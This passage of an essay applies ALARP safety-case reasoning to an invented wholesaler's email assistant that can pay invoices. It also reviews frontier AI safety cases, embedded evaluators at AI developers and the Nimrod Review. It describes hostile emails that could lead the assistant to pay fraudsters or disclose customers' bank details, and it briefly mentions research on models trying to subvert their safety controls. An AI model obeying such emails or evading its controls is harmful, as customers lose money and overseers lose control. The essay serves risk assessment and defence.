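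HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn circular on major chemical sites, reduces the safety case's discussion of options to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Many operators prefer to write about what they did do. NOPSEMA's *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022), from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, warns them against "selling" the chosen design and says they probably can't show a risk is ALARP without mentioning the discarded options. In its example, an operator fits an engine room with carbon dioxide fire suppression. The gas can suffocate the crew, so the operator has to explain why it didn't choose an alternative such as water mist. A quarantine can also create new risks, for instance by retrieving the wrong customer's record.

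### A safety case for the mail assistant

The wholesaler's safety case could fit on one page. This example uses the same invented figures as the cost comparison, with a disproportion factor of 2.

1. Claim: the assistant is safe enough to answer outside email and pay invoices for the next 12 months, and the remaining risk is ALARP.
2. Context: one assistant, on its current model, handles 50,000 emails a year. It can pay up to £5,000 at a time and £100,000 a day. The claim lapses if anyone changes the model or its permissions.
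3. Hazards: a hostile email could make the assistant pay a fraudster or disclose customers' bank details. It could also pay an invoice twice without any attack. Because it could give dangerous advice about chemicals, it sends the full safety sheet instead of answering in its own words.
4. Upper limit: the daily cap keeps the loss from diverted payments over an unwatched weekend to £200,000, half of what would bankrupt the firm.
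5. Good practice: the assistant runs in a sandbox with short-lived credentials and logs it can't edit. The payment software rejects unknown accounts, a clerk approves payments that don't match an order, and a named person can shut the assistant down at any hour.
6. Evidence: none of 300 varied hostile emails succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 1%. In a trial on old email, a full quarantine spoiled 7% of tasks.
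7. Rejected option: quarantining every task would cost £226,000 a year and prevent £54,000 of harm. The ratio of 4.19 is more than twice the disproportion factor.
8. Adopted option: the firm will quarantine payments to new or changed accounts and any task that opens customers' bank details. This costs £58,800 and prevents £43,200 of harm, a ratio of 1.36.
9. Residual risk: the expected loss is about £16,800 a year from attacks and £10,000 from ordinary mistakes. The finance director accepts it.

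The firm can reject the full quarantine in step 7 only because of the check on bank accounts in step 5. Without that check, the ratio for the quarantine would be 1.67, and the firm would have to adopt it. So the firm can't treat a failure of the check as a minor fault.

The firm also has to decide what happens while the vendor builds the partial quarantine. NOPSEMA expects an operator to delay an activity until its safeguards are in place. Here, staff would handle the risky 5% of tasks until the quarantine is ready.

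### The examiner's questions

An examiner should first ask whether the firm considered cheaper and partial options. The wholesaler considered a partial quarantine but not the obvious option of having the clerk approve every payment, which would cost £9,000 more a year. If the clerk performed like Anthropic's testers, this would prevent between £3,900 and £7,600 of the diverted payments that the account check misses, so the ratio of cost to losses prevented would be between 1.2 and 2.3. The firm might well have to adopt it.

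But once the risky tasks are in quarantine, the clerk has less harm left to prevent, and the ratio rises above 4. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) describes how one safeguard can make another look like poor value in this way. It suggests also considering how certain each safeguard is to work, and preferring those that prevent harm to those that limit it afterwards. By both measures, the quarantine is probably better than a tired clerk. The wholesaler can reject the extra approvals, but it should have written down why.

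An examiner should next ask who chose the numbers. Suppose the vendor estimated that a quarantine removes 90% of the risk, an engineer guessed that 5% of tasks carry 80% of it, and the finance director picked the disproportion factor. The vendor wants a sale and the director wants to save money, so the examiner should ask both for their reasons. The engineer's guess matters less, because the partial quarantine passes as long as those tasks carry more than about 54% of the risk. The examiner should also ask how many test emails the firm sent in total, in case someone kept testing and reported only the clean run.

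Then the examiner should check whether a modest change in the numbers reverses the result. Doubling the attack success rate to 2% lowers the ratio for the full quarantine to 2.09. Reducing the spoiled tasks from 7% to 2% lowers it to 2.33. Neither change alone reverses the result, but together they lower the ratio to 1.17, and the firm would have to quarantine everything. Both changes are plausible, so the rejection is less secure than it appears from the ratio of 4.19. The firm could cheaply settle the share of spoiled tasks by having an engineer repair the plans that failed and repeating the trial.

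The choice of the partial quarantine also depends on how many tests the firm ran. With about 440 clean tests instead of 300, the firm could have estimated a success rate low enough to justify refusing even that option. A firm that tests less may therefore have to buy more protection, which seems right when the burden of proof is on the firm.

The fourth question is whether anyone tested the safeguard as installed. The vendor's 90% might come from a benchmark, where no one had to connect the quarantine to the wholesaler's payment software. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents found several vulnerabilities that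 Anthropic had missed. For the wholesaler, the most important test is whether a hostile email can get the unprotected version of the assistant to open a customer's bank details.

Finally, the examiner should ask who bears the residual risk. The account check mostly protects the firm's own money, so customers bear most of the remaining risk, about £14,000 of the £16,800 if the partial quarantine reduces both kinds of loss equally. In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more to reduce it. Here the finance director is accepting the risk, although the customers who bear most of it were never asked. The firm could make this fairer by promising to reimburse them, which would also give it a better reason to keep the risk low.

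### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use safety cases for the most capable models. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The model is presumed unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the developer has to show that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It does so by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to cause one. The case expires once the model has improved by more than a set margin.

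An argument from inability is of little use to the wholesaler, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still pay a fraudster. Buhl and colleagues expect this argument to stop working for frontier models too, as those models become more dangerous. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to show either reliably.

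Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, but their safety argument rests on design decisions they made over years to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that don't explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. One published template, for example, goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

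They add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's record in other industries, and lose that justification if they drop the techniques those industries use. That's fair, but it doesn't show that those techniques would work on AI. Their own example, about weapons and deceptive models, combines findings from separate papers and doesn't assess a real system. They also suggest that ALARP helps when a model has a tiny chance of causing human extinction, since the severity otherwise seems infinite. It's hard to see how, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm.

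Their main complaint also applies to firms that buy agents. The wholesaler can't see how its model was trained, but it decides what the assistant may do. If it had started its safety case before connecting the assistant to the bank, someone would have had to justify that connection. A firm that starts afterwards tends to treat the connection as fixed and look for safeguards to add.

No developer appears to have published a full safety case for a deployed agent in 2025 or 2026. The closest documents are risk reports. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 report covers the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section, then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers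 to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. These reports estimate the size of a risk, so they are a poor model for a firm that must explain why it rejected a particular safeguard.

### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "an accident waiting to happen" in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013). The review found that the aircraft's safety case could have prevented the loss.

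The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated writing the safety case as paperwork. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that the review traced the loss to design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and that earlier incidents should have been a warning. Haddon-Cave also said that people had come to treat fuel leaks as normal.

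Thirty years of flying is much better evidence than anyone will ever have for most AI agents, and it was still misleading. A wholesaler whose AI assistant has had a quiet first year could easily make the same assumption and start to treat an occasional odd payment as normal.

### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Even a conscientious writer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases have bad effects on developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. People ought to write safety cases this way, but the team that wrote the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to and did not.

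Bloomfield and colleagues offer a more practical remedy, which is for writers to record "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong or its support weak. A test email that gets the mail assistant to pay a stranger is a reason to think the claim is false. If the 300 test emails were too alike, the claim might still be true, but the tests would hardly support it. A reviewer can go further and write a counter-case, arguing as strongly as possible that the assistant is unsafe. The wholesaler could give this job to someone outside the team and let that person choose the next hundred test emails.

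Haddon-Cave recommended that organisations write their own safety cases and keep them shorter, since the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the one for the Nimrod. In-house writers know the system better, but they also have more to lose from a bad result, so they need an independent reader. He also wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", to shift attention from proving safety to finding danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. A counter-case seems better than a risk case, because the firm still has to argue that its system is safe.

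How well safety cases work is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that they give false assurance, and found little empirical evidence that they are effective, although most practitioners believe they are. The clearest benefit of a safety case is probably that a reader can find the weak step in its argument. In the wholesaler's case, that is the step where two plausible changes reverse the result.

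### Who examines the case, and what they may see

An offshore operator in Australia must submit its safety case to NOPSEMA, which can reject it. The wholesaler has no equivalent regulator for diverted payments, so it needs an independent reader with the authority to stop a launch. An insurer or a large customer might also ask to see the case.

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have been working inside the largest AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic can't publish some safety-relevant material because it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic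 can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

Those redactions were extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

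A reader of that assessment therefore gets the claims without much of the evidence. This matters more because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still better than a company's own assurance, since METR saw the material and can say where the gaps are. But the public can't check the argument and has to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. The team has "scoped rules of access" and the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded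 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord on superintelligence, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

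Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This is close to examining a safety case, and would give evaluators something definite to report. Apollo Research does this work itself, so it has an interest in there being more of it, but it also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. None of these evaluators will look at the wholesaler's permissions or payment software, so a good report on the underlying model would support one step in the firm's argument, and the firm would have to support the rest itself.

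### What reopens the decision

A duty-holder has to keep its risks and safeguards under review. HSE's withdrawn circular on major hazards lists changing circumstances, advances in technology and new knowledge as reasons for a review. The wholesaler can set its own triggers for review in the safety case.

| Trigger | What the wholesaler should do |
|---|---|
| An incident or near miss | Find the cause and re-estimate the attack success rate |
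| A new model | Repeat the hostile emails and the trial on old email |
| A new permission | Re-estimate the loss. If the payment limit and daily cap rose tenfold, the ratio for the full quarantine would fall to 1.67 and the firm would have to adopt it |
| A new attack | Try it on the installed assistant, including the quarantined part |
| A cheaper safeguard | Reconsider the full quarantine if its total cost falls below £108,000 a year |
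| Changed good practice | Follow the new standard, or show that the firm's own method works as well |

Some changes are too gradual to trigger a review. If hostile emails rose from 100 a year to about 210, the full quarantine would become reasonably practicable, but no one would notice the change from any single email. The claim in the safety case therefore expires after 12 months, even if nothing seems to have happened.

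### Reverse ALARP, and when a safeguard may go

Some operators have used cost-benefit analysis to argue that they should be allowed to remove an existing safeguard because the savings outweigh the added risk. NOPSEMA calls this "reverse ALARP" and doesn't accept it, because the law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The arithmetic is often wrong as well. Suppose that new tests put the upper limit on the mail assistant's attack success rate at 0.5%. At that rate, the partial quarantine's ratio is 2.72, so the firm could have declined to buy it. But if the firm has already paid for the plans and policies, which made up £30,000 of the annual cost, keeping the quarantine costs £28,800 a year and prevents £21,600 of harm. The ratio for keeping it is therefore 1.33, well below the disproportion factor of 2.

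The argument for removing a safeguard is more tempting when it breaks near the end of a system's life, because repairing it would protect people for only a short time. Oil & Gas UK still requires the repair, reasoning that any safeguard the operator installed must be good practice. That reasoning goes too far, since some firms install more than good practice requires, and HSE lets them return to the accepted standard. But the rule prevents an operator from letting its safeguards fail one by one and excusing each loss by the short time left. If the account check broke three months before the wholesaler was due to replace the assistant, the wholesaler should repair the check or stop the payments.

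A duty-holder can relax a safeguard when the risk has fallen. HSE accepts this if sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly less dangerous than people thought, provided the new arrangements still keep the risk ALARP. Its withdrawn circular called such cases exceptional and gave two examples: a substance found to be far less toxic, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Oil & Gas UK also allows an operator to leave out a safeguard if the hazard it was meant to control has gone.

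The wholesaler could therefore drop the partial quarantine if it took away the assistant's access to both payments and bank details. It could also argue for dropping the quarantine if a new model resisted more than 900 varied hostile emails, though not merely because a year had passed without incidents. After that many emails, the ratio for keeping the quarantine would rise above 2.

Safety law doesn't cover most of these losses, so it wouldn't stop the firm from removing the quarantine sooner. Data protection law might, since the quarantine protects customers' bank details. The firm should also check what it has promised customers, and record its reasons before it switches anything off.
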